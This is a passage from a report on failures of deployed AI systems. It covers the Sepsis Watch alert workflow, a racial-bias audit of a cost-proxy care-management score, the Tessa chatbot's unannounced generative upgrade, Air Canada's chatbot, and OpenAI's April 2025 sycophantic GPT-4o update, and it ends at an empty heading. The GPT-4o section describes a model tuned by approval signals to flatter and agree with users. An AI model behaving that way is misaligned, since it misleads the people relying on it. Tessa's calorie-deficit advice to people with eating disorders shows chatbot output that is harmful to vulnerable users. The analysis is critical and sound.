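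Before Duke University Hospital introduced Sepsis Watch, it had tried automated warnings that caused alarm fatigue and did not improve outcomes, according to *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020). For Sepsis Watch, Duke developed its own deep learning model and sent the results to rapid response nurses, who normally help with deteriorating patients around the hospital.

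From November 2018, one of these nurses monitored the whole emergency department remotely on a tablet. Black cards marked patients who already met the criteria for sepsis, and red cards marked those at high risk. There were about 21 such patients a day on average. For each, the nurse read the medical record and telephoned the attending physician, the senior doctor responsible for the patient. If the doctor agreed that sepsis was likely, the nurse tracked the "bundle", a set of tests and treatments that Medicare expects hospitals to complete within three and six hours.

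For *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (2020), Sandhu, Lin and colleagues interviewed eight of the nurses and seven emergency physicians a few months after the launch. The nurses mostly trusted the model. The physicians were less impressed, and one described every call as "completely disruptive to workflow". But physicians also said a call got their attention immediately, whereas they tended to ignore automated pop-ups.

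The nurses learned to make the calls more welcome. They grouped several patients into one call, avoided shift changes and asked whether it was a good time to talk. Some mentioned details from the patient's record to show that they had read it. Elish and Watkins (2020), in *Repairing Innovation*, call this "repair work" because people had to mend working relationships that the new system had disrupted. According to HealthExec's *Duke U thinks health AI through*, which relays reporting by the news site STAT, the two researchers found that the work was difficult and emotional and affected nurses' well-being.

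Nurses also had to answer doctors' questions about a model they could not explain. *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* quotes Dina Sarro, a nurse who worked on Sepsis Watch, on what happened when doctors asked why the model had flagged a patient: "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm." An accuracy study would not measure the nurses' work, and a hospital that copied the software without assigning anyone to do that work might get much less from the model.

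The interviews also pointed to a possible fault in the model. One physician said that whenever he ordered blood cultures, he got a Sepsis Watch call about the same patient an hour later. This resembles the leakage in Epic's model, where a doctor's own suspicion raised the score. Duke's developers had deliberately included clinicians' actions as inputs because this improved the model's measured performance. Duke later stopped requiring calls when a physician had already ruled out sepsis or started treatment, which made the alerts less annoying but did not change the model.

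This fieldwork was not fully independent of the project, because four of the 15 people interviewed had helped to design Sepsis Watch and Elish is a co-author of the paper by Sendak and colleagues. That paper reports that before the launch, 62% of Duke's sepsis patients received antibiotics within three hours, but it gives no results from after the launch. A later review, *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*, cites this baseline figure to support a claim that Sepsis Watch improved care.

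### From score to treatment

Suppose a man arrives at Duke with an infection that is developing into sepsis. The table shows the steps at which his alert could be lost or delayed, with evidence from other hospitals that measured the same steps.

| Step | How the alert can be lost or delayed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Data reach the model | Test results or vital signs are missing or late | Duke's data failed to update once in the six-month pilot |
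| The score crosses the threshold | The model misses the patient | A Duke physician had two patients go to intensive care without a call; TREWS missed 18% of cases |
| The nurse sees the card | She is busy elsewhere in the hospital | Duke's nurses combined the role with other duties |
| The nurse decides to call | She waits for more information | Duke's nurses sometimes waited even when the score was high |
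| The call reaches the physician | He is resuscitating someone | One nurse described waits of an hour or two |
| The physician agrees | The patient looks stable, and the nurse does not press the point | TREWS clinicians did not confirm 29% of the true cases they evaluated |
| The instructions reach the bedside | The physician has to find the resident and the nurse | Duke's physicians described this as a burden |
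| The patient gets the drug and follow-up tests | The order waits, or nobody repeats a test | Visible alerts cut the time from order to dose at MetroHealth; Duke had often missed follow-up items |

Testing the model could expose only the faults in the first two rows. Duke found one of the others through staff feedback. At first, the rapid response nurse told a charge nurse when treatment was overdue, and the charge nurse was supposed to tell the bedside nurse. This extra handoff did not work well, so Duke had the rapid response nurse call the bedside nurse directly.

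Physicians received weaker feedback than nurses, who got data on the program's success. Several physicians said they wanted to hear about patients whose sepsis they had missed and the model had detected. Without this information, a physician would mostly remember the unnecessary calls. Duke planned to send reports on individual patients to the clinicians who had treated them.

### Results from other hospitals

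A change in who receives sepsis alerts can coincide with much faster diagnosis. *An electronic warning system helps reduce the time to diagnosis of sepsis* (Westphal, Pereira and colleagues, 2018) covers a decade of changes at a hospital in Joinville, Brazil. The median time from triage to diagnosis was 19 hours 20 minutes at the start, 12 hours 40 minutes when staff searched for cases by hand, and 2 hours 10 minutes after the hospital began sending electronic alerts to its telephone service. But doctors' awareness of sepsis may also have grown over those years, and the move from manual to electronic detection changed how cases were found as well as who was alerted.

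Boussina and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model*, studied an emergency department alert that went to nurses, who chose to notify a physician about 55% of the time. The department sent the alert to nurses because they opened patients' charts often, while a physician with 15 to 20 patients might not open the right chart in time to see it. After the alert went live, in-hospital sepsis mortality fell by 1.9 percentage points and completion of the sepsis care bundle rose by 5 points, according to *Role of Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care Medicine*. Tarabichi warns against relying on such before-and-after comparisons, since recorded sepsis mortality tends to fall over time anyway, perhaps because of new treatment standards or because hospitals label milder cases as sepsis.

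A cluster-randomized trial at a Thai hospital provides stronger evidence of a smaller effect. It compared 256 sepsis patients treated with a machine-learning alert with 318 treated without it. The alert raised the share who received antibiotics within an hour from 60% to 68%, but the median time fell only from 50 minutes to 46. The hospital was already much faster than MetroHealth, so the alert had less delay to remove. Some of Duke's emergency physicians similarly said that they already thought about sepsis constantly and that the tool would be more useful elsewhere.

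Other alerts have made no measurable difference. *The Ramathibodi early warning score as a sepsis screening tool* (Suttapanit, Dangprasert and colleagues, 2022) compared patients before and after a Bangkok emergency department changed its screening method. Patients did not receive antibiotics any sooner with the new score.

*Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* (Kim et al., 2024) pooled 18 studies that measured mortality and found a 19% lower risk of death with an alert system. Admissions to intensive care did not differ significantly. The average combines results from very different tools and workflows, and pooling does not remove confounding from the studies that were not randomized.

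Evidence on what happens when clinicians use sepsis alerts is still scarce compared with evidence on the alerts' accuracy. A 2025 review, *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, found that only three of its 11 studies had measured the clinical effects of using the alert. In the August 2026 letter *From AUC to Action*, Kshatri argues that hospitals should judge alerts by whether they change care safely, including their effects on overtreatment, and not by AUC alone.

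### Whether workflow or model quality matters more

The MetroHealth trial is the best evidence that workflow matters. The same model scored both groups, so the difference in treatment came from showing clinicians the score and involving a pharmacist. But because the trial used only one model, it cannot show that workflow matters more than accuracy. Duke changed both the model and the workflow when it replaced its earlier warnings with Sepsis Watch. The TREWS hospitals combined a fairly accurate model with a well-designed response process, and nobody can tell from their records which of these led clinicians to answer so many alerts.

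The model's accuracy and the workflow also affect each other. A model that produces many false alerts uses up the time and goodwill the workflow depends on, and a workflow built on alerts can't help patients the model never flags. Accuracy therefore limits how many patients the alerts can help, and the workflow largely determines how many of those patients benefit. Hospitals that already treat sepsis quickly have less to gain from an accurate model or a good workflow.

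A trial could separate the effects of the model and the pharmacist by testing an older and a newer model, each with a flag alone and with a flag plus a pharmacist. Staff who treat patients in several groups may carry habits from one group to another, which was one of Duke's reasons for not randomizing. Hospitals can reduce this problem by switching the alert on and off for everyone in alternate weeks, as Leisman, Deng and colleagues did from December 2020 to November 2021 (*Effect of Automated Real-Time Feedback on Early-Sepsis Care*). Staff might still remember in an "off" week what they learned in an "on" week, so the comparison could understate the alert's benefit.

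## An algorithm audit: healthcare cost used as a stand-in for need

Developers often cannot train a model on the quantity its users care about, so they train it on a measurable substitute, called a proxy label. Epic's first sepsis model used the time at which clinicians intervened. A commercial score that US hospitals used to pick patients for extra care had a simpler proxy, the cost of each patient's care. The score predicted that cost, and hospitals treated the prediction as a measure of how much help the patient needed. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score.

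### How a score led to extra care

"High-risk care management" programs give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional primary care appointments. Because the help is expensive and places are limited, hospitals and insurers use software to choose candidates. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year. Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) identifies the audited tool as Impact Pro, a product of Optum, which UnitedHealth Group owns.

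The audit covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015, all of them insured. Each year the software used the previous year's insurance claims to score every patient. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the program. If a patient scored above the 55th percentile, the hospital sent the primary care doctor information from the patient's records and asked the doctor to consider enrollment.

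Researchers usually have to study commercial algorithms from the outside, so they can document a disparity but not explain it. Obermeyer and colleagues had the algorithm's scores, the claims data behind them, the definition of the label, and records of the patients' later costs, diagnoses and laboratory results. They could therefore measure a disparity, trace it to a design choice and train alternative models on the same patients. They had no contact with the manufacturer until they had finished.

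An article from Brookings argues that regulators can audit an algorithm for this kind of bias by checking its scores against the outcome it ought to predict, so vendors can keep their trade secrets. That is probably enough to find a disparity, but explaining this disparity required knowing that the software predicted healthcare cost.

### Equal need, unequal cost

The program is meant to find patients with a high need for care, but its software predicts what each patient's care will cost over the next year. Cost rises with need, but it also depends on how easily the patient can get care. If two groups have the same need and the second has less access, the second group's care will cost less, and a model that predicts cost accurately will rank that group lower. Predicting cost more accurately does not help, because the difference in cost is real.

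The numbers in this example are invented. Each chronic condition leads to $2,000 of care a year for a patient with full access. Patients in group 1 have full access, while those in group 2 get 70% of the care they need. The model predicts every patient's cost perfectly.

| Patient | Group | Chronic conditions | Cost next year | Rank by cost | Rank by need |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5 | $10,000 | 1 | Joint 1 |
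| B | 1 | 4 | $8,000 | 2 | Joint 3 |
| C | 2 | 5 | $7,000 | 3 | Joint 1 |
| D | 1 | 3 | $6,000 | 4 | 5 |
| E | 2 | 4 | $5,600 | 5 | Joint 3 |

If the program has two places, they go to A and B, although C is sicker than B. If it has four, D gets in ahead of E, who has more conditions. An analyst who compared the predictions with the bills would find no errors. The model can produce this ranking without data on which group a patient belongs to, because last year's bills already reflect access to care. Impact Pro's inputs also excluded race.

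*Measurement and Fairness* (2019) treats the problem as one of measurement. Nobody can observe how much each patient would benefit from the program, so the developers used cost, which a billing system records. This makes need a stand-in for benefit, and cost a stand-in for need. The audit tested only the second substitution. The first is also open to question, since the sickest patients may not be the ones whom extra nursing helps most.

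### What the audit found

A score is calibrated across groups when people with the same score go on to have the same average outcome, regardless of group. Obermeyer and colleagues checked calibration for cost and then for health.

Black and white patients with similar scores went on to have similar healthcare costs, but the Black patients were sicker. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8, a difference of 26%. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anemia than white patients with similar scores.

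The two results are consistent because Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Black patients in the sample still cost more on average, $8,442 a year against $7,540, because they were sicker, and their average score was slightly higher. Someone who compared only those averages would have had no reason to think the score understated Black patients' needs.

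Everyone in the sample had insurance, so lack of coverage cannot explain the gap in spending. The researchers suggest two other explanations. Poverty makes it harder to get to a clinic or take time off work, and discrimination or distrust can affect how doctors and patients interact. They cite a trial in which Black patients accepted more preventive care when their doctor was Black. They could not determine from the audit how much each explanation contributed.

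The most quoted result comes from a simulation in which the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients from below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The Black share of the group above the cutoff rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The paper's abstract calls this the percentage of Black patients receiving additional help, which is easy to misread. The figure is the percentage of automatically identified patients who were Black, and many of the identified patients never enrolled. The simulation also used illness recorded during the year the software was meant to predict, so it measures the size of the disparity but does not forecast what a better model would achieve.

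The audit also did not measure harm to patients' health. Brian Powers, a co-author, told HMP Global Learning Network that there was "moderate quality evidence" that care management improves patient-reported health and sometimes prevents hospital admissions. He thought it reasonable to infer real consequences from that evidence, and it is, but their size is unknown.

### The effect of changing the label

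To test the label directly, the researchers trained three new models that differed only in what they predicted. They trained the models on two-thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. "Avoidable" costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays. The table describes the patients whom each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
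|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models captured a good share of every outcome, so their overall accuracy barely showed that the choice of label mattered. But switching the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of the group.

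Total cost was also a questionable thing to predict, even for a hospital that cared only about its budget. According to the researchers, care management works mainly by preventing the crises that put people in hospital. In the table, the model trained on avoidable costs captured more of those costs than the total-cost model did, and it flagged more Black patients.

When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated their analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients across the country. Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. This result is important because the original audit covered one health system and the company had no obvious interest in confirming its findings. The researchers and the company then experimented with a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, leaving the rest of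 the process unchanged. The excess fell 84%, to 7,758 conditions. The researchers went on working with the company, unpaid, in the hope of getting such a change into a future version.

### The vendor's public reply

UnitedHealth was less conciliatory in its statement to the press, which said the researchers had confirmed that the model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". Morse reports in *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm* that Optum also called their conclusions misleading, arguing that hospitals should combine the cost model with other information, above all the doctor's knowledge of the patient.

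The calibration results support the first point. The audit also has some evidence on the second, which resembles the "only advises" defence that Leveson rejected. Of the patients the hospital enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected from choosing at random among patients with similar scores. Obermeyer and colleagues interpret the difference as a small correction by doctors, but they report a p-value of 0.83 for it, so there is little reason to think that doctors corrected anything. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band of scores would have raised the share to 26.9%. Enrollment also depended on eligibility rules, but human review did not remove the disparity.

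On 25 October 2019, New York's health commissioner and its superintendent of financial services asked UnitedHealth to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it. Their letter said state law barred insurers from relying on a discriminatory algorithm, according to *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims* (Becker's Hospital Review). It is unclear how the inquiry ended or whether Optum changed the product.

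### Whether alignment research would have caught the fault

Of the failures considered so far, this one is the hardest to reconcile with the claim that studying the model misses the causes that matter. Alignment researchers study how to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, and a proxy label is one kind of misspecified objective. *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021) explains the problem as an alignment researcher might, by comparing algorithms to genies that grant wishes literally. Anyone who knew that the label was cost and that the program was for people in need could have seen the mismatch. Measuring it took only scores and patient records. Changing the label removed most of the disparity in the manufacturer's data and required no change to any hospital's workflow.

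Researchers have since partly automated the search for a better label. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* describes AEquity, a tool that compares how well a model can learn each possible label for each group. The researchers report that a sample of 1,024 patients was enough to identify the least biased of the three labels in the table above. But they already knew which label the audit had found to be biased, and someone still had to supply the alternative labels.

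The model did exactly what its developers specified, and that specification came from outside the model. Insurers had begun to use contracts that made hospitals bear some of the cost of care, so hospitals had a reason to identify expensive patients. Insurance claims record costs precisely but have no field for need. The whole industry also judged these products on how well they predicted cost. The Society of Actuaries, for example, compared ten widely used algorithms, including this one, on that basis. A vendor that switched to predicting illness would probably have looked worse in that comparison.

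Ordinary tests of the model would not have revealed the problem either. Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues write that no basic check can reveal a wrong target, because such checks measure only how well the model predicts the target it has. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* likewise argues that a conventional validity study would have found the model valid. The data alone also cannot determine the right target. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms*, explain that several causal accounts can fit the same dataset, so a modeler needs outside knowledge to choose among them. Here that knowledge was about access to care. Health researchers had known for at least two decades that the health system spent less on Black patients with the same needs.

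Whether predicting cost was the wrong objective depends on how the score is used. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) notes that some developers do want to find costly patients to reduce spending. The same model could be right for a finance office preparing next year's budget and wrong for allocating nurses, and no one could tell from its formula how it was being used.

Part of this dispute is about whether the training objective counts as part of the model. *Unsafe at any AUC* treats alignment as work on a component, and setting objectives as one of the human and organizational processes around that component. By that definition, choosing cost as a stand-in for need was an organizational cause. But if model-centric analysis includes the training objective, as it usually does in alignment research, it could have found this fault. In that case, the claim that only a study of the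 organization could have found it is false.

To find the fault, an analyst would have had to ask what the score was for. An analyst who accepted cost as the label and tested how well the model had learned it would have reported a success. Physicians and economists found the fault by comparing the scores with patients' health. Alignment researchers could also have found it, but this case does not show whether they would have looked. Some model evaluators now routinely ask what a score is for. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* includes an item on whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs.

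The organizational account better explains why the industry settled on cost and kept using it, but it has less direct evidence. Obermeyer and colleagues did not speak to the manufacturer before finishing their analysis, so they inferred its reasons from the program's goals and industry practice. *Unsafe at any AUC* states that the developers were worried about bias and failed to see that their proxy hid it. The exclusion of race from the inputs is consistent with this claim, but the audit the paper cites does not describe what the developers were thinking. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* suggests that data scientists, compliance staff and clinicians may each have lacked knowledge that would have exposed the problem. This is also plausible, but only interviews or internal documents could confirm it.

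### Other proxies and possible remedies

Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues say they have since found the same bias in work with other partners, and they list more labels that carry a similar risk. A model that predicts missed appointments cannot distinguish patients who chose not to come from those who had no transport. A model meant to predict the onset of a disease usually predicts a billing code for it, which also depends on the patient's doctor and insurance. At one medical center, they found that the standard emergency triage index, which relies partly on how many resources a nurse expects a patient to use, caught critical conditions much better in white patients than in Black patients. These examples come from the researchers' own consulting and research, and the playbook gives few figures, so they are weaker evidence than the original audit.

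A better label may still be biased. Patients have to see a doctor before anyone can diagnose a chronic condition, so a count of diagnoses also understates the needs of people with poor access to care. Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend checking scores against several measures of health, including laboratory results.

Sometimes developers have data only on the proxy. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler et al., 2023) revisits the care management case and finds that a model trained on cost can become both fairer and more accurate about need if developers leave out some of its inputs. The invented example shows how this can happen. A model that saw only the number of chronic conditions would predict the average cost at each level: $8,500 for patients A and C, $6,800 for B and E, and $6,000 for D. It would rank the patients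 correctly by need but predict cost less accurately, so a developer who judged it by its stated objective of predicting cost would reject the improvement.

Another approach is to model how the proxy goes wrong. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) applies this to diabetes, which often goes undiagnosed. The model assumes that a person is diagnosed when an underlying quantity passes a threshold, and that the threshold depends on the person's health insurance. It predicted actual diabetes better than ordinary regressions trained on diagnoses. However, setting the thresholds again required prior knowledge of the health system, in this case of how insurance affects diagnosis.

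The US health department's technology office finalized a rule that requires transparency about predictive tools in electronic health record systems, according to Penn LDI's *Health Care Algorithms Can Improve or Worsen Racial and Ethnic Disparities*. Disclosure would help with this kind of fault if vendors named the predicted variable and someone at the hospital checked whether it matched the program's purpose. Impact Pro calculated its scores from insurance claims, so a rule about health record software might not cover every similar product.

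## Case records of chatbots: vendor updates, unclear ownership and missing handoffs

Obermeyer and colleagues could trace the fault in Impact Pro because they had its scores, its training label and the patients' records. Outsiders rarely get that much data on a chatbot. The public usually learns about a chatbot failure from the companies involved, journalists or a legal dispute, and the accounts often conflict. Responsibility can also be unclear, because one company (the vendor) may build and maintain a chatbot that another organization (the deployer) offers to the public.

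### Tessa as researchers tested it

Tessa was a chatbot for preventing eating disorders. Psychologists and psychiatrists based it on Student Bodies, an online program that worked better with a human moderator, but moderation made it too expensive to offer widely. They built Tessa with software from X2AI, which later became Cass. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes the design. Tessa led users through an introduction and eight conversations on topics such as body image, exercise and bingeing, and the researchers wrote its replies in advance.

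Tessa used an algorithm to judge whether a user's comment was positive, negative or unclear, which helped it give a suitable reply. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* argues that Tessa was therefore never truly rule-based. The objection to the label is fair, but the algorithm only helped to select replies that people had written and could not compose new advice.

Prewritten replies could still do harm. When Tessa asked users when they had felt best about their bodies, one said it was when they were underweight and could see their bones. Tessa praised the user for remembering a moment of confidence. The researchers found such exchanges by reading transcripts every month for six months, which took no more than 60 hours in total and covered up to 52,129 comments from 2,409 users. They replaced most of the automatic praise with neutral wording. They also wrote replies for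 questions Tessa could not handle, telling users so and returning them to the script. They found only a few minor errors in the 26,305 lines of comments they reviewed from 10 March 2020 onward.

A randomized trial then compared Tessa with a waiting list among 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder. *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021) reports that concerns about weight and shape fell more in the chatbot group, by about a fifth of a standard deviation after six months. The odds of remaining free of a clinical eating disorder were about twice as high in the chatbot group (odds ratio 2.13, 95% confidence interval 1.26 to 3.59). Depression and anxiety did not differ between the groups. The benefits were modest but useful for a cheap program. The trial showed that Tessa was better than nothing for women at risk, but it did not compare Tessa with a person.

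Tessa was not built for people who already had an eating disorder. When someone's answers to the screening survey indicated one, the researchers excluded them and gave them details of the treatment directory and helpline run by the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US nonprofit.

### The update to Tessa and the closure of the helpline

NEDA put Tessa on its own website in February 2022. Later that year, Cass added generative AI, which composes new text, to its products, according to *Wall Street Journal* reporting relayed by Futurism. In Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), Cass's chief executive, Michiel Rauws, called the change to Tessa a "systems upgrade" with an "enhanced question and answer feature" and said NEDA's contract covered it. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said that Cass never told NEDA about the change and that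 NEDA would not have approved it. Both could be right if the contract allowed upgrades without requiring notice.

On 31 March 2023, Thompson told helpline volunteers that NEDA was closing the service and would "begin to pivot" to AI-assisted technology, including Tessa. She later said that the two decisions were separate and that NEDA had never meant Tessa to provide the human connection the helpline offered. The helpline had about 200 volunteers and six paid employees, four of whom had recently moved to unionize, according to VentureBeat's *Eating disorder response chatbot taken offline following accusations of harm* (2023). Fortune (2023) reported that NEDA blamed the closure on growing legal liability and waiting times, while former workers called it anti-union.

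The closure made people more likely to bring Tessa the questions they used to bring to the helpline. Faith Fischetti, a volunteer, tried some of those questions on Tessa and told KFF Health News that it gave her unrelated links. According to Gizmodo, people in crisis could still text a separate, volunteer-staffed service that NEDA had a contract with.

In late May, Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had recovered from an eating disorder that began in childhood, asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. The reply included resources for "healthy eating habits". When she asked for details, Tessa recommended weekly weight loss and a daily calorie deficit, advice that can worsen an eating disorder. Maxwell sent screenshots to NEDA, which took Tessa down less than 24 hours later, on 30 May.

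NEDA first said that someone had "hacked" Tessa. It told Cheddar News that its arrangement with the vendor allowed "zero opportunity for generative programming". Thompson told VentureBeat that traffic had risen by 600% as "bad actors" tried to trick the chatbot, and that only 0.1% of more than 25,000 messages had been off-message. NEDA later blamed the change Cass had made. This last explanation fits the evidence best, since Maxwell had opened with an ordinary question and Cass confirmed adding the generative feature. The 0.1% amounts to about 25 messages, but most of the 25,000 probably had nothing to do with dieting, so the share of bad answers among people who asked about weight could have been much higher.

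### Why the trial no longer applied

The trial's result still holds for the program the researchers tested. But by 2023 Tessa included a feature the trial had not covered, and its users were visitors to an eating disorders website, many of whom presumably already had an eating disorder. The new feature also addressed the most common problem Chan and colleagues had reported, which was Tessa's inability to respond to unexpected comments. They had handled such comments with a reply saying that Tessa did not know the answer. Those replies may have looked like a defect, but they were a safeguard, and the upgrade removed it if it replaced them with generated answers.

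Chan and colleagues had warned that reviewers must keep reading transcripts after a program is "finalized", because any change can introduce new faults. They had seen this happen when a new reminder broke the unsubscribe command. It is unclear who, if anyone, regularly read Tessa's transcripts after NEDA launched it.

NEDA did receive some complaints. In October 2022 it passed on screenshots from the head of another eating disorders charity, showing Tessa urging her to replace "unhealthy" snacks with fruit. The wording soon disappeared. Rauws said it came from Tessa's prewritten script, but Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who had helped lead the research team, denied that her team had written it. Nobody has publicly accepted responsibility for the text. Rauws also said that NEDA notified Cass in early 2023 about a bad answer from the generative feature. Thompson told Michigan Public that she did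 not know what he meant. If Rauws is right, someone at NEDA had seen a generated answer months before NEDA publicly denied that Tessa could produce one.

In Leveson's terms, NEDA's managers had an outdated model of the process they were supposed to control. The operators at Moerdijk had made a similar mistake by relying on a fact about an earlier version of their catalyst.

Testing the model could have exposed the harmful advice, as Maxwell showed in a single conversation, but someone first had to know that there was a new version to test. Cass did not publish details of the generative model, so its training objective cannot be examined. The tests that researchers ran in 2020 would not have explained, in any version, why nobody retested Tessa. Finding that out requires studying how Cass and NEDA divided the work.

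### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information that a page on the same website contradicted. The best record of the case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt visited the airline's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. According to the reply, passengers who had already traveled could claim the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt booked flights in both directions for a total of $1,630.36 and applied for a partial refund on 17 November.

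Air Canada did not grant the refund, and the two sides were still exchanging emails in February 2023. On 5 February, Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chat. Three days later, nearly three months after the chatbot's error, a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot.

An employee might have caught the error on the first day. Moffatt also telephoned the airline on 11 November, and a representative quoted a bereavement fare of about $380 each way. There is no evidence that they discussed whether Moffatt could apply after traveling. Moffatt had no reason to ask again, and the representative apparently did not receive the chat, so probably had no way of knowing what the chatbot had written.

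Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, paraphrased this as a claim that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and noted that the airline had not explained its argument. He wrote that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

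The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on its website. Optum had similarly said that hospitals should supplement its score with doctors' knowledge. But doctors know things about a patient that the score doesn't include, whereas Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of the website more than another. Rivers found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages.

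Someone could have found the wrong answer by asking the chatbot about each of the airline's policies and comparing its replies with the policy pages. The tribunal's decision does not explain why the reply and the policy page disagreed. An employee may have written the reply incorrectly, the policy may have changed afterwards, or a language model may have composed the reply. These causes have different remedies, and a scripted chatbot would have no training objective to examine, but Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about what kind of chatbot it was.

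Rivers found negligence by inferring a lack of reasonable care from the contradictory information and the airline's failure to explain it, without any evidence of how staff maintained the chatbot. Hedley (2024), in a message to other legal scholars titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called the ruling a "low-level decision" that analyzed the problem only superficially. The ruling is reliable on what the customer saw and what the airline argued, but much less informative about the cause.

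### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI built GPT-4o and offered it to the public through ChatGPT, so no outside vendor was involved. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, so that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week later, is unusually detailed about how this happened.

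In the final stage of training, the model writes responses to prompts, several reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. The signals include correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

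An example with invented numbers shows how this can work. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If approval counts for 20% of the total, the honest answer scores higher overall, 7.4 to 6.6. If approval counts for 50%, the same scores put the flattering answer ahead, 7.5 to 6.5. OpenAI did not publish its actual weights, and it said that each change had looked beneficial on its own.

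OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update generally looked good before release. In A/B tests, which compare how different users respond to different versions, the small group who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, and several were concerned about its tone and style. None of the evaluations required for launch measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance. The safety evaluations that could block a launch focused mostly on malicious users.

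OpenAI weighed the positive numbers against its testers' doubts and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call". One problem was that the A/B tests relied on thumbs-up ratings, users' preferences and usage patterns. Thumbs-up ratings had also helped to train the model, so a bias toward flattery could raise its scores in both training and testing, and the test results gave OpenAI less independent confirmation than they seemed to.

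OpenAI employees later gave the *New York Times* a less flattering account. The newspaper interviewed more than 40 current and former staff, according to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. Four employees said that users preferred the new version and were more likely to return to it daily, according to the Khaleej Times reprint, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. The Decoder's summary of the same report says that the team responsible for the model's behavior found it too sycophantic and warned against releasing it, but managers put engagement first. OpenAI's own account says that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. The two accounts agree that OpenAI gave favorable numbers more weight than its testers' judgment, but they disagree about how clear the warning was.

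Once the update was public, OpenAI monitored it over the weekend and concluded by Sunday, 27 April, that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced, though The Decoder reports that it also had problems with sycophancy.

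OpenAI's first explanation, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had put too much weight on short-term feedback. Someone examining the reward signals could have anticipated this model-level cause, because user approval is a stand-in for helpfulness, much as cost was a stand-in for medical need. The size of the shift depended on the weights and on the other changes, so measuring it would have required a test for sycophancy.

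The second account added an organizational cause, the way OpenAI weighed the evidence. Both causes needed a remedy. Correcting the reward signals would have made this update less sycophantic, but the same launch process could still have let through the next unwanted behavior that no evaluation measured. A better launch process might have stopped the update, but OpenAI would still have had to fix the training. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to let behavior problems block a launch even when A/B results look good. It also promised to announce small updates, after releasing this one with too little information about what had changed.

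### Lawsuits over deaths

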